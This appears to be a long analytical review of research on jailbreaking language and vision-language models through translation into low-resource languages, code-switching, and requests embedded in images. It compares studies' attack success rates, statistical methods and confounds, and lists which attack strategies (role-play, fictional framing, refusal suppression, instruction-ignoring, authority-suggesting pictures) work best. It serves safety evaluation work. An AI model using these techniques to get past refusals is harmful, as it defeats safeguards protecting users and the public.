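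This is less of a problem when comparing typed text with images in one language, because the judge reads the same language both times. The comparison can still be skewed, because a model may describe an image instead of answering the request in it, and a judge may score descriptions differently from answers.

### What agreement figures measure

When most answers are harmless, two raters can agree almost all the time without agreeing on which answers are harmful. Suppose they judge 100 answers:

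| | Rater B: harmless | Rater B: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmless | 90 | 5 |
| Rater A: harmful | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected if each rater handed out the same number of labels at random. Each calls 95% harmless and 5% harmful, so chance agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

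A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these raters do slightly worse than chance. Gwet's AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share that the raters call harmful. With $\pi = 0.05$ this is 0.095, and

$$AC1 = \frac{0.90 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095} \approx 0.89$$

These raters never agreed that an answer was harmful. Kappa reflects this, but AC1 largely does not, so the usual explanation, that kappa is unreliable when one category dominates, is only partly true. If the raters had agreed that 45 answers were harmful and 45 were harmless, and disagreed on the other ten, raw agreement would still be 90%, and both statistics would be 0.80.

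Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80–0.83 between people and GPT-5.2. This is reassuring because the agreement is well above what a shared tendency to call answers safe would produce. Agreement was 0.96 for English alone, so it was probably weaker in the other languages.

Ford and colleagues needed versions of these statistics for nine raters and a five-point scale. Gwet's AC2 extends AC1 to ordered ratings and counts close ratings as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also handles ordered ratings, but it estimates chance agreement from how often each rating occurs, much as kappa does. For the 100 answers above, alpha is also about -0.05. Most of Ford and colleagues' ratings were 1, so AC2 and alpha give different results. For GPT-5's answers in Spanish, AC2 is 0.96 and alpha is 0.32.

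Ford and colleagues attribute the low alphas to the skewed ratings. The worked case also suggests that raters agreed GPT-5 was mostly harmless but often disagreed about which answers were the exceptions, and the success rate depends on those answers. If one person rates an answer 1 and another rates it 2, AC2 with their weights gives about 94% credit because the ratings are adjacent, but the success rate treats the 1 as a failure and the 2 as a success. A high AC2 therefore supports their harm ratings better than their success rates.

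The raters' overall AC2 appears as 0.974 in the text and 0.874 in the detailed results. The lower figure is more plausible, since AC2 was 0.908 for the English panel and 0.916 for the Spanish panel. Alpha is also lower for all raters together (0.533) than for the English panel (0.785) or the Spanish panel (0.670). The combined calculation probably treats an English answer and a Spanish answer to the same prompt as one item, so real differences between the answers count as disagreement between raters.

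### Separating prompts, raters and conditions

Ford and colleagues have 52,272 ratings, but from only 18 people and 363 scenarios. Ratings by one strict person tend to resemble each other, as do ratings of one easy scenario, so counting them all as independent evidence would make the results look too precise. A mixed-effects model allows for this. In simplified form, with $p$ as the probability that a rating counts as a success:

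$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{channel}} + \beta_{\text{language}} + u_{\text{prompt}} + v_{\text{rater}}$$

The $\beta$ terms are fixed effects, the differences the researchers want to measure. Ford and colleagues also include interactions between these effects, as well as attack strategy and type of harm. The last two terms, $u$ and $v$, are random intercepts. Each prompt has its own $u$, which is higher if the prompt tends to succeed, and each rater has their own $v$, which is higher if they readily see harm. The model treats both as draws from a wider population and estimates how much they vary.

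This matters a lot here because the prompts differed more than the models did. The comparison of GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same 363 scenarios for both, so differences in scenario difficulty largely cancel out, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.32 to 1.56. The comparison of role-play with distracting noise uses different scenarios for each, 127 for role-play and 33 for noise. A few unusually effective scenarios could shift that result, so its interval is wider, from 1.02 to 4.04.

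Even so, the narrow intervals probably understate the uncertainty. A random intercept allows a prompt to be easier overall, but not easier specifically in Spanish or on one model. The formula also has no term for the individual answer. Nine people rated each answer, so if GPT-5 happened to produce one bad answer, up to nine ratings would count it as a success, and the statistical model would give them too much weight as evidence about GPT-5.

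Statistical adjustment cannot separate the effect of language from differences between the panels, because the American raters saw only English answers and the Mexican raters only Spanish ones. If the Mexican panel were stricter by some amount $d$ on the log-odds scale, the data would determine only the sum $\beta_{\text{language}} + d$. The rater intercepts account for chance differences in who joined each nine-person panel, but not for a systematic difference between the two groups. Close agreement within a panel doesn't rule out such a difference, since all nine raters could be strict. Ford and colleagues could have estimated $d$ if bilingual raters had scored answers in both languages. Comparisons of models within one panel are more reliable than comparisons between languages, because a uniform difference in strictness would shift every model in the same direction without changing their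 order.

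## Does changing the language of a written request weaken a model's refusals?

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests with Google Translate and sent the translations to GPT-4. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to less than 1% of the original English requests, but to 79% of them in at least one of the low-resource languages tested.

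Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more systematically in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests with human translations into three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the English requests. Across the other nine languages, the average was 10.2% for ChatGPT and 6.0% for GPT-4, and unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. With the same answers, counting a request as a success if it worked in any language raised the rates to 44.8% for ChatGPT and 27.3% for GPT-4. The choice of languages and the counting rule may therefore explain most of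 the gap between GPT-4's 6.0% average and the 79% that Yong and colleagues reported.

Even the early studies found that models' comprehension declined along with their safety. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found that GPT-4 gave more harmful answers in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. They also found that only 80% of its answers in low-resource languages were relevant, compared with almost 100% in high-resource languages.

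Other researchers mixed several languages within one request, which linguists call code-switching. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, had GPT-4o blend the MultiJail translations, using about eight languages per request. They tested the commercial models in May and June 2024. Three of their ten models show the range of attack success rates:

| | English | Chinese | Korean | Javanese | Mixed |
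|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 18.1% | 19.4% | 21.0% | 26.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 37.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 6.4% | 13.4% | 8.9% | 3.2% |

GPT-4o and Mistral get worse from left to right, but Claude 3 Sonnet does not. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained it on these requests, since many come from the company's red-teaming data.

Yoo and colleagues' 13.7% English success rate for GPT-4o is much higher than the rates of under 1% that Deng and colleagues found with the same 315 requests. But Yoo and colleagues also found a refusal phrase in 99.2% of GPT-4o's English answers, so nearly all of the English answers they counted as successes must have contained one. Without those answers, their English rate would also have been under 1%.

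One study found that adding more languages to a request made it more effective at getting past a model's refusals, but *Multilingual Blending* (2024) found that mixtures with too many languages worked less well. *Multilingual Blending* also tested languages one at a time. On GPT-4o, the most effective were Greek and Filipino, which succeeded only 5.8% of the time.

This work led to the belief that a model's refusals are weaker in languages with less training text. A 2026 literature review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, still describes this as a consistent finding and repeats the 79% figure.

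### Smaller effects and more exceptions

More recent test results are less uniform. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English requests and to 35 (9.3%) of the 375 translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. That is a real gap, but the rate is far below 79%. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* found that single translated requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu were ineffective against ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, although longer conversations in those languages were more effective.

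Whether translating a request weakens refusals depends largely on the model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, which covers 59 languages, the open models Olmo, Gemma and two versions of Apertus gave unsafe answers 2.4 to 4.4 times as often to translated requests as to the English originals. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B kept its rate of unsafe answers low on one of the test sets without refusing many harmless requests. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), most of the six models tested refused less and gave more harmful answers in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, though much of the apparent safety was safety-by-failure, meaning that the models failed to give a usable answer rather than refusing.

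A few results contradict the usual belief that models are safest in English. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared ten languages and found English the safest for open models but among the least safe for Claude Sonnet.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A success rate cannot explain a pattern like this because it combines several causes in one number. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes by sending the MultiJail requests in all ten languages to 16 commercial models, mostly small, inexpensive ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, from fairly predictable to very random, giving 61 configurations in total. They repeated every request ten times and collected 1.9 million answers.

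Their statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here each model configuration is a student, each request is a question and a safe answer is a correct one. For request $i$, model configuration $j$ and language $L$:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

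The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Four of the terms do most of the work:

- $\theta_j$ is the model's robustness, its general tendency to answer safely.
- $\beta_i$ is the hardness of the request, meaning how easily it gets an unsafe answer in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty of the language, which applies to every request in it.
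- $\tau_{iL}$ is the language gap of one request, the extra difficulty that it has in language $L$ after allowing for everything else.

The term $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts for a model that is unusually strong or weak in one language, and $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. English is the reference language, so $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are zero in English.

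Take an invented model with robustness 2, a request with hardness −1 and $\alpha = 1$:

| Case | Number inside $\sigma$ | Chance of an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 − (−1) = 3 | 4.7% |
| Bengali, with language difficulty 0.3 | 3 − 0.3 = 2.7 | 6.3% |
| Bengali, and this request has a gap of 2 | 2.7 − 2 = 0.7 | 33.2% |
| Bengali, no gap, but the model is stronger in Bengali by 0.8 | 2.7 + 0.8 = 3.5 | 2.9% |

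In the third row, the problem is in the request, perhaps because of a bad translation. In the last row, the model is safer in Bengali than in English, even though Bengali is generally a harder language.

The equation alone does not determine the values of $\tau$ and $\gamma$, because raising every $\tau$ in Bengali by 1 and lowering $\gamma$ by 1 would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their $\tau$ values close to zero. $\gamma$ and $\delta$ have a similar problem, since "Bengali is hard for every model" and "every model is weak in Bengali" predict the same answers. Only the statistical assumptions separate these two terms, so their estimated sizes are less reliable than the equation's predictions.

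The values of $\tau$ also depend partly on the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with each of the other nine languages, any two lists of the 100 requests with the largest gaps shared about 55 requests on average.

They tested their equation by predicting answers they had left out of the fitting. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions based only on the language scored 0.53, and those based only on the model scored 0.70. Using the model's results in the same language raised the score only to 0.71. The average for the same request in the same language scored 0.89, and the full equation scored 0.94. Knowing the language therefore helps very little in predicting whether an answer will be safe unless one also knows the request.

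### Models that do worse in English

For 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest attack success rate of all ten languages. These 22 are not all independent, because many are the same model at different settings. They include all 16 configurations of Grok (four models at four settings), all four of DeepSeek's single model and two of Claude's five. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, English had the highest rate for six of the 16 models. If language made no difference, that would happen by chance for one or two.

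In the published rates, the reversal is large only for Grok. Across its 16 configurations, the success rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which had rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The incomprehension check on Grok rules out misunderstanding as the main cause. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so its reversal is probably based on few answers.

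GPT models mostly followed the older pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with XSafety, a separate set of requests that its creators had translated with Google Translate. Again, 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal isn't specific to MultiJail. But eight of the Grok configurations were no longer in the group, and eight GPT configurations had joined it. So the reversal does occur with other requests, but which models show it depends on the requests used.

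One possible explanation is that both sets of requests were first written in English, and requests may be more effective in their original language. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely because it should affect all models alike, whereas the reversal tends to appear in models from the same family. I would give that argument only partial weight if models differ in how much they rely on English phrasing. Nobody has yet traced the reversal to anything inside the models.

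### What mistranslation explains

Three native speakers rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of all 315 MultiJail requests, which people had translated by hand. They found 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and noticed problems in another 66, for a total of 11%.

Bad translation still explained very little of the overall pattern, with automated quality scores accounting for about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. It had a clearer effect on the largest gaps, since six of the top 50 involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

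The largest gaps came from a request about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. The Bengali version is about how to warm a car. Its $\tau$ is 8.2, four times the gap in the invented example, and 57% of the answers to it counted as unsafe. In the Bengali version of another request, about selling drugs to children, "drugs" became "medicine".

Here the translation removed the harm, yet the model looked less safe, which is the opposite of safety-by-failure. A model has no reason to refuse to explain how to warm up a car. Either the models guessed the intended meaning, or the judge marked harmless answers as harmful, which would be a flaw in the test. The same request also had very large gaps in Swahili, Thai, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian, so "hot-wire" may trigger refusals in English and have no equally obvious equivalent in other languages.

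Some large gaps remained even where the translation was perfect. The native speakers looked at 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a mention of the FBI or a US Social Security number. Because there were so few cases, Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible contributor.

### Seventy-nine languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 19, 2026) came to a conclusion much closer to the original belief. The study tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For requests that a model had handled safely in English, it measured how often the translated version got an unsafe answer. This bypass rate averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model.

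Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier analysis of the same tests, and Migone's name appears on a Welo Data (2026) conference document. The company sells multilingual evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the result. By its account, the requests came from five existing datasets, including MultiJail. Commercial software translated the requests, people checked samples, and an automated grader scored over 210,000 answers, about 270 per model in each language.

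As with any success rate restricted to English-safe requests, chance alone can produce some of this. Suppose that language makes no difference at all, and that request $i$ has the same chance $p_i$ of an unsafe answer every time. If these chances have mean $\bar{p}$ and variance $s^2$, the expected bypass rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,p_i}{\sum_i (1-p_i)} = \bar{p} - \frac{s^2}{1-\bar{p}}$$

When requests succeed 20% of the time on average, the bypass rate depends on how consistent the model is. The rate is zero, the correct value, if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. It is 15% if half never succeed and half succeed 40% of the time, and 20% if every request succeeds 20% of the time.

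The formula's result can never exceed $\bar{p}$, so chance could produce a bypass rate of 21.9% only in a model that gave unsafe answers at least 21.9% of the time anyway. Welo Data found some such models, with high unsafe rates in every language and a rise of less than 6 percentage points outside English, and chance may account for much of their bypass rate. In its most vulnerable group, the unsafe rate rose by 20 to 25 points. That rise was measured across all requests, not only those answered safely in English, so selection cannot explain it.

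A direct check would be to send the English requests again. The share of English-safe requests that fail on the second try is due to chance, and subtracting it from the bypass rate gives an estimate of what translation adds.

### Unstable rankings and garbled text

Migone calculated the bypass rates from the same answers under three conditioning rules, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

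Ranking models by bypass rate, the share of requests handled safely in English that fail in translation, can make a model look better because it is less safe in English. Suppose Model A handles 50 of 100 requests safely in English, and 10 of those fail in translation, a bypass rate of 20%. Model B handles 90 safely, including the same 50, and 27 fail, a rate of 30%. Model A looks better, but on the 50 requests that both handled safely in English, only 5 fail for Model B, a rate of 10% against Model A's 20%. Model B's overall rate is higher because it also includes the harder requests that only Model B refused in English.

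Garbled translation is a separate problem. Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models. However, the riskier languages also tended to have more broken translations, which confounds the comparison. Welo Data had earlier reported 60 to 90% higher odds of an unsafe answer in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families than in low-resource Indo-European languages, and attributed this to training data. Some of the difference may instead come from the translation software.

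The evidence for differences between models is stronger. All ten received the same translations, so a garbled Zulu sentence cannot by itself explain why one model does worse than another in Zulu. Some models might handle garbled text better than others, but Migone found that the differences remained after every control for garbling.

### How far the two studies conflict

| | Zhang and colleagues | Migone |
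|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, in 61 configurations | 10 |
| Languages besides English | 9, of which 3 low-resource | 78, all low-resource |
| Translation | By people | By commercial software, according to Welo Data |
| Main measure | Share of all answers that are unsafe | Share unsafe among requests with a safe English answer |
| Range across models | 2.3% to 28.1% | 21.9% to 44.4% |

Part of the conflict comes from using different measures. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. If its results in the two languages were unrelated, 12.3% of the requests it handled safely in English would get unsafe answers in Bengali. Migone's method would then report a bypass rate of 12.3%, even though Grok was almost 10 points safer in Bengali. The bypass rate can be positive even when a model is safer in the second language, because it leaves out requests that get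 unsafe answers only in English.

The choice of measure can't explain the gap between the two studies' rates, though. If a model handled 90% of English requests safely, a bypass rate of 21.9% means that it gave unsafe answers to at least 19.7% of all the translated requests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the Claude, DeepSeek and GPT configurations gave unsafe answers to an average of between 2.3% and 6.6% of requests across ten languages. The two studies used different requests and different graders, which could explain some of the gap.

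The choice of languages probably explains more. Bengali is Indo-European and Javanese is Austronesian, and Welo Data found relatively small gaps in both families. Swahili belongs to the riskier Niger-Congo family but is one of its best-resourced languages. Akinode and colleagues compared African languages written in the Latin script and found that the higher-resource ones had fewer harmful answers and fewer deflected ones, with Swahili the most stable. Results from MultiJail's three low-resource languages may therefore be a poor guide to languages with far less text.

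Very poorly resourced languages do seem to weaken many models' refusals, though translation quality makes the size of the effect hard to measure. But a language's resources do not predict how a particular model will behave in it, and some models' refusals are weakest in English. Zhang and colleagues have published their data, with ten runs of every request, so anyone could calculate Migone's bypass rate for Grok and subtract the share of refusals that fail on a second English run.

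## Does putting a request into an image weaken a model's refusals?

Early tests suggested that putting a request into an image greatly weakens refusals. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) presented harmful English requests as typographic images to six open vision-language models, which gave harmful answers 82.5% of the time on average. Later tests that more closely matched the requests being compared have found much smaller effects, and some models gave fewer harmful answers when the request came with an image.

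### Why images looked like the weak point

Words in an image may not set off refusals that a model learned from typed text. The open models of 2023 usually joined an image encoder to a language model that had already had safety training, and most developers did not rigorously test the combined system. The developers of three of the six models, all versions of MiniGPT-4, trained only the connector between the two parts. Gong and colleagues argue that this kind of training gives the image vectors the right meaning without linking them to refusals, so the model can read a harmful request in an image but has not learned to refuse it in that form.

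The 82.5% reflects more than the effect of putting a request into an image, because FigStep also rewords each request and adds a harmless typed instruction. Gong and colleagues report that moving a single harmful word into an image is not enough to jailbreak a model built on a strictly aligned language model.

The weakness also varied between models from the start. In January 2024, Li and colleagues turned text jailbreaks into images and had GPT-4V grade the models' answers. GPT-4V gave its own answers 9.6 out of 10, while the open models' scores ranged from 1.4 for Fuyu-8B to 7.3 for a version of LLaVA. Without scores for typed versions of the same jailbreaks, we can't tell how much the images contributed.

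Pictures can also add context to a typed request. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) paired each harmful query with a relevant picture from Google Images and with an unrelated one. The relevant pictures raised the attack success rate considerably, while models tended to refuse when the picture was unrelated. The proposed explanation is that a relevant picture activates the parts of the model that connect vision and language, which developers typically train without safety data, and that the language model's own refusals dominate when the picture is unrelated. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that a relevant picture makes a harmful request look more like an ordinary question about a photograph.

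Attackers can also optimise pixels directly, which is harder to do with words. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimised images jailbroke models more effectively than optimised text.

Some researchers still believe that images get past safeguards built for text. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tests 17 models, assumes that combining channels creates weaknesses that "easily bypass unimodal safeguards".

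### The same scenarios with and without a picture

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025), who worked at the data-annotation company Appen, tested this premise with matched pairs of prompts in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 363 scenarios in American English: 167 about illegal activity, 128 about unethical behaviour and 68 about disinformation. They wrote each one twice, as text alone and with an image, using the same attack strategy both times. The later English–Spanish comparison in *Same Model, Different Weakness* uses the same scenarios.

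The image versions use the three constructions described earlier: harmful text beside a harmless image, text inside an image and a harmless caption on a harmful image. The strategies fall into six classes. The last column gives the estimated chance of success for a typical scenario, averaged over models and over both versions:

| Strategy | What the prompt does | Scenarios | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
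| Role-play | Gives the model a character or an invented situation | 127 | 28.5% |
| Strategic framing | Offers a respectable reason for the request | 62 | 18.2% |
| Refusal suppression | Forbids the model to decline | 54 | 15.3% |
| Ignoring instructions | Tells the model to disregard earlier instructions | 41 | 4.7% |
| Response priming | Supplies an opening or a pattern for the answer | 39 | 17.9% |
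| Noise | Surrounds the request with distractions | 33 | 8.7% |

The other seven scenarios mostly combined strategies. Their estimated success rate was 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 94% because there were so few of them.

In May and June 2025, Ford and colleagues sent all 726 prompts to four models and collected 2,904 answers. Seventeen annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, without knowing which model had produced an answer or whether the prompt had included an image. They skipped no answers except those to prompts they had written themselves, which left 47,408 ratings:

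| Model | Text only | With an image | Odds ratio, text against image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% | 10.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 7% | 3.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% | 1.2 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% | 0.4 |
| Average | 35% | 31% | 2.0 |

Ford and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful answer from any model. But their published rates match the share of individual ratings above 1, the rule used in their later study. Counting only ratings of 3 or more lowers all the rates but does not change the pattern, with averages of about 28% for text and 24% for images.

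The text-only prompts therefore did slightly better overall, which Ford and colleagues had not expected. But this result depends on GPT-4o. Across the other three models, the average is about 37% for text and 38% for images, and the odds ratio falls to about 1.1. A safer conclusion is that images made GPT-4o much harder to jailbreak in this test, Claude somewhat harder and Qwen VL Plus easier, and made little difference for Pixtral.

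The text and image versions also match less closely than those in a purely typographic test. In one pair, the text version names a singer and asks for her home address, while the image version shows a photograph and asks about "the person in this picture". A model that cannot identify the singer, or that has learned not to identify people in photographs, will look safer in the image version for reasons unrelated to how it handles address requests. This could explain some of GPT-4o's drop, though the published rates do not show how much.

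The red-teamers could also revise and resend a prompt after a refusal. This would bias the comparison towards one channel if they revised one version more persistently than the other, or found text easier to adjust than images.

The study also cannot show which use of images works best. Ford and colleagues report no significant difference between the three constructions, but their regression appears to estimate one effect per construction across both the text and image versions. A scenario that works well with its text inside an image may work just as well when typed. Comparing their results with FigStep's would require the success rates of the 89 scenarios with text inside an image and of their typed versions.

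### Varying one factor at a time

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, point out that most tests of image jailbreaks build one fixed combination of words and picture for each harmful task. If the attack succeeds, nobody can tell whether the phrasing, the picture or the form of the instruction made the difference. Their benchmark, from August 2026, varies four factors separately:

- Harmful intent, meaning the underlying goal, such as committing a particular kind of fraud. There are 272 intents in nine domains.
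- Prompt framing, with six options. The prompt can present the request as academic analysis, a fictional story, a structure to complete, computer code, a system role or a discussion with a safety rationale.
- Visual meaning, with five kinds of picture. These show danger, a work scenario, a professional role, an identity credential or an authorisation document.
- Instruction carrier, with two options. The instruction arrives either as typed text or as words printed in an image.

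Every combination appeared once, so each model received 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 prompts, and the 16 models gave 261,120 answers in total. GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5, meaning actionable harmful help, counted as a success. This rule is much stricter than the one Ford and colleagues used. GPT-5's scores agreed closely with those of human experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.97 and a success rate within 0.3 points of theirs.

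The average attack success rate ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 judged its own answers, which might have lowered its rate, but the second-lowest rate, 9.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also low.

For each model, Wang and colleagues report the gap between the most and least effective option of each factor. Averaging these gaps over the 16 models gives:

| Factor | Options | Average gap | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
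|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt framing | 6 | 55.7 points | 8.8 (GPT-5) | 90.8 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| Instruction carrier | 2 | 13.3 points | 0.8 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 50.5 (LLaVA-OneVision-1.5) |
| Visual meaning | 5 | 5.7 points | 0.8 (GPT-5) | 11.3 (GLM-4.6V) |

Six options will usually span a wider gap than two, even if the factors matter equally. If the rates were scattered at random in a bell curve, the gap would be about 2.2 times as wide. The gap for framing is more than four times the gap for the carrier, so the number of options does not explain it away. (The gap between the most and least effective intents is larger still, at 73 points, but it compares the extremes of 272 options.)

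Averaged over the models, the success rate ranged from 23% for requests framed with a system role to 64% for those framed as a fictional story. Framing therefore usually mattered far more than whether the instruction was typed or printed in an image. The only exception was LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, with a gap of 35.3 points between framings and 50.5 points between typed and printed instructions.

### The meaning of the picture

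The small gap for visual meaning compares one relevant picture with another. To measure what a relevant picture adds in the first place, Wang and colleagues also tested prompts with irrelevant pictures and with none:

| Accompanying picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Nature scene | 35.5% |
| Random noise | 35.5% |
| Blank | 37.0% |
| Danger | 43.2% |
| Professional role | 43.6% |
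| Work scenario | 44.9% |
| Identity credential | 45.2% |
| Authorisation document | 47.7% |

This supports *MM-SafetyBench*'s finding that a picture weakens refusals when it relates to the request. The mere presence of an image added at most 2.2 points, while a relevant picture added between 8.5 and 13. However, each model's rate combines typed instructions with instructions shown as images of words, so the "none" baseline apparently means that no other picture accompanied the instruction, not that the instruction was always typed.

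Random noise had a much larger effect in *Lingua-SafetyBench*, but that check covered only three models, and questions that referred to a missing picture may have inflated the result. *MMJailBench* covers more models and keeps the intent the same across images, so its smaller figure is probably the better estimate of an irrelevant image's effect.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that pictures suggesting authority, such as permits and identity cards, weaken refusals most, perhaps because they make a request seem legitimate. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that relevant pictures in general weaken refusals. In the full benchmark results, attacks using authorisation documents succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, only 1.4 points more than those using pictures of danger (45.3%). Authorisation documents were the most effective pictures for eight of the 16 models, and pictures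 of danger for four. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded relatively often even without a picture.

### Typed or printed instructions

Instructions printed in an image succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for typed ones. Typed instructions succeeded more often in all 18 subcategories of harm, by 5.8 to 12.5 percentage points.

Some of the printed instructions may have failed only because the models misread them. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculate a conditional attack success rate, which leaves out every answer that GPT-5 flagged as missing the point of the instruction:

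$$CASR = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers. GPT-5 flagged 4.1% of the answers to printed instructions and 0.4% of the answers to typed ones as obvious misreadings. Excluding these answers raises the rates to 42.3% for printed instructions and 50.9% for typed ones, so these misreadings account for only about 1.5 points of the 10-point difference.

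Individual models differ a great deal from that average, though. The published gaps for the carrier show the size of each model's change but not its direction. If printing had lowered the success rate for every model, the average drop would equal the average gap of 13.3 points. It is only 10.1 points, so printing must have raised the rate for at least one model, and the increases must total about 25 points. Three of the gaps are larger than that, so they must be drops: 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. The average drop among the other 13 models is only about 3 points.

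Misreading could still explain much of the drop in a single model. Even if the 16 models misunderstood only 4.1% of printed instructions on average, one of them could have misunderstood up to two-thirds while the rest understood all of theirs. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a small open model, the drop might therefore be safety-by-failure, meaning that the model misunderstood requests rather than refusing them. Conditional rates for each model would settle this.

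### What changes when a study adds an image

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed different things and started from different baselines:

| Study | Baseline | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Plain typed question | Reworded request in an image, with a harmless typed instruction | Large increase |
| *MM-SafetyBench* | Harmful typed query with an unrelated picture | Relevant picture instead | Large increase |
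| Ford and colleagues | Typed scenario with an attack strategy | Version rebuilt around an image | 4-point drop on average; from a 22-point drop to a 13-point rise by model |
| Wang and colleagues, pictures | Framed instruction with no picture | Relevant picture added | Rise of 8 to 13 points |
| Wang and colleagues, carrier | Framed instruction typed beside a picture | Same instruction printed in an image | 10-point drop on average |

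Some of these changes have opposite effects. In *MMJailBench*, adding an authorisation document raises the success rate by an average of 13 points, while printing the instruction instead of typing it lowers the rate by an average of 10. If the two effects add, someone who made both changes would find a rise of only 3 points and might conclude that images hardly matter.

The baseline success rate limits how much an image can increase it. If a model refuses nearly every plain question, anything that gets past its refusals produces a large effect. Role-play or a fictional story may already get past them, which leaves less for an image to add. Every instruction in *MMJailBench* has some such framing, and half of the typed ones succeed.

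However, putting a plain request into an image doesn't always make it more likely to succeed. When Derner and Batistič sent the same unframed English requests as text and as images, the images raised the success rate for GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it for Llama 4 Scout. This is one of the cleanest tests of the channel itself, because the requests had no image-specific wording or added picture.

The models' age probably matters too. FigStep's 82.5% comes from open models of 2023, some of which had little or no safety training after their developers attached the image encoder. This result is good evidence that refusals learned from text did not automatically carry over to images in those models, but it does not show that the same gap exists in models trained to refuse harmful images.

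### Frontier models in January 2026

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2...*, tested five more recent systems on both text and images. Their measure is the safe rate, the share of answers that were either refusals or harmless, mostly according to an open classifier called Qwen3Guard. The first two columns average several ordinary tests in each channel, without deliberate jailbreaks. The last two give the results on sets of image attacks:

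| Model | Text tests | Image tests | MM-SafetyBench | VLJailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 92.1% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 82.5% | 90.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 83.3% | 89.9% | 60.6% |
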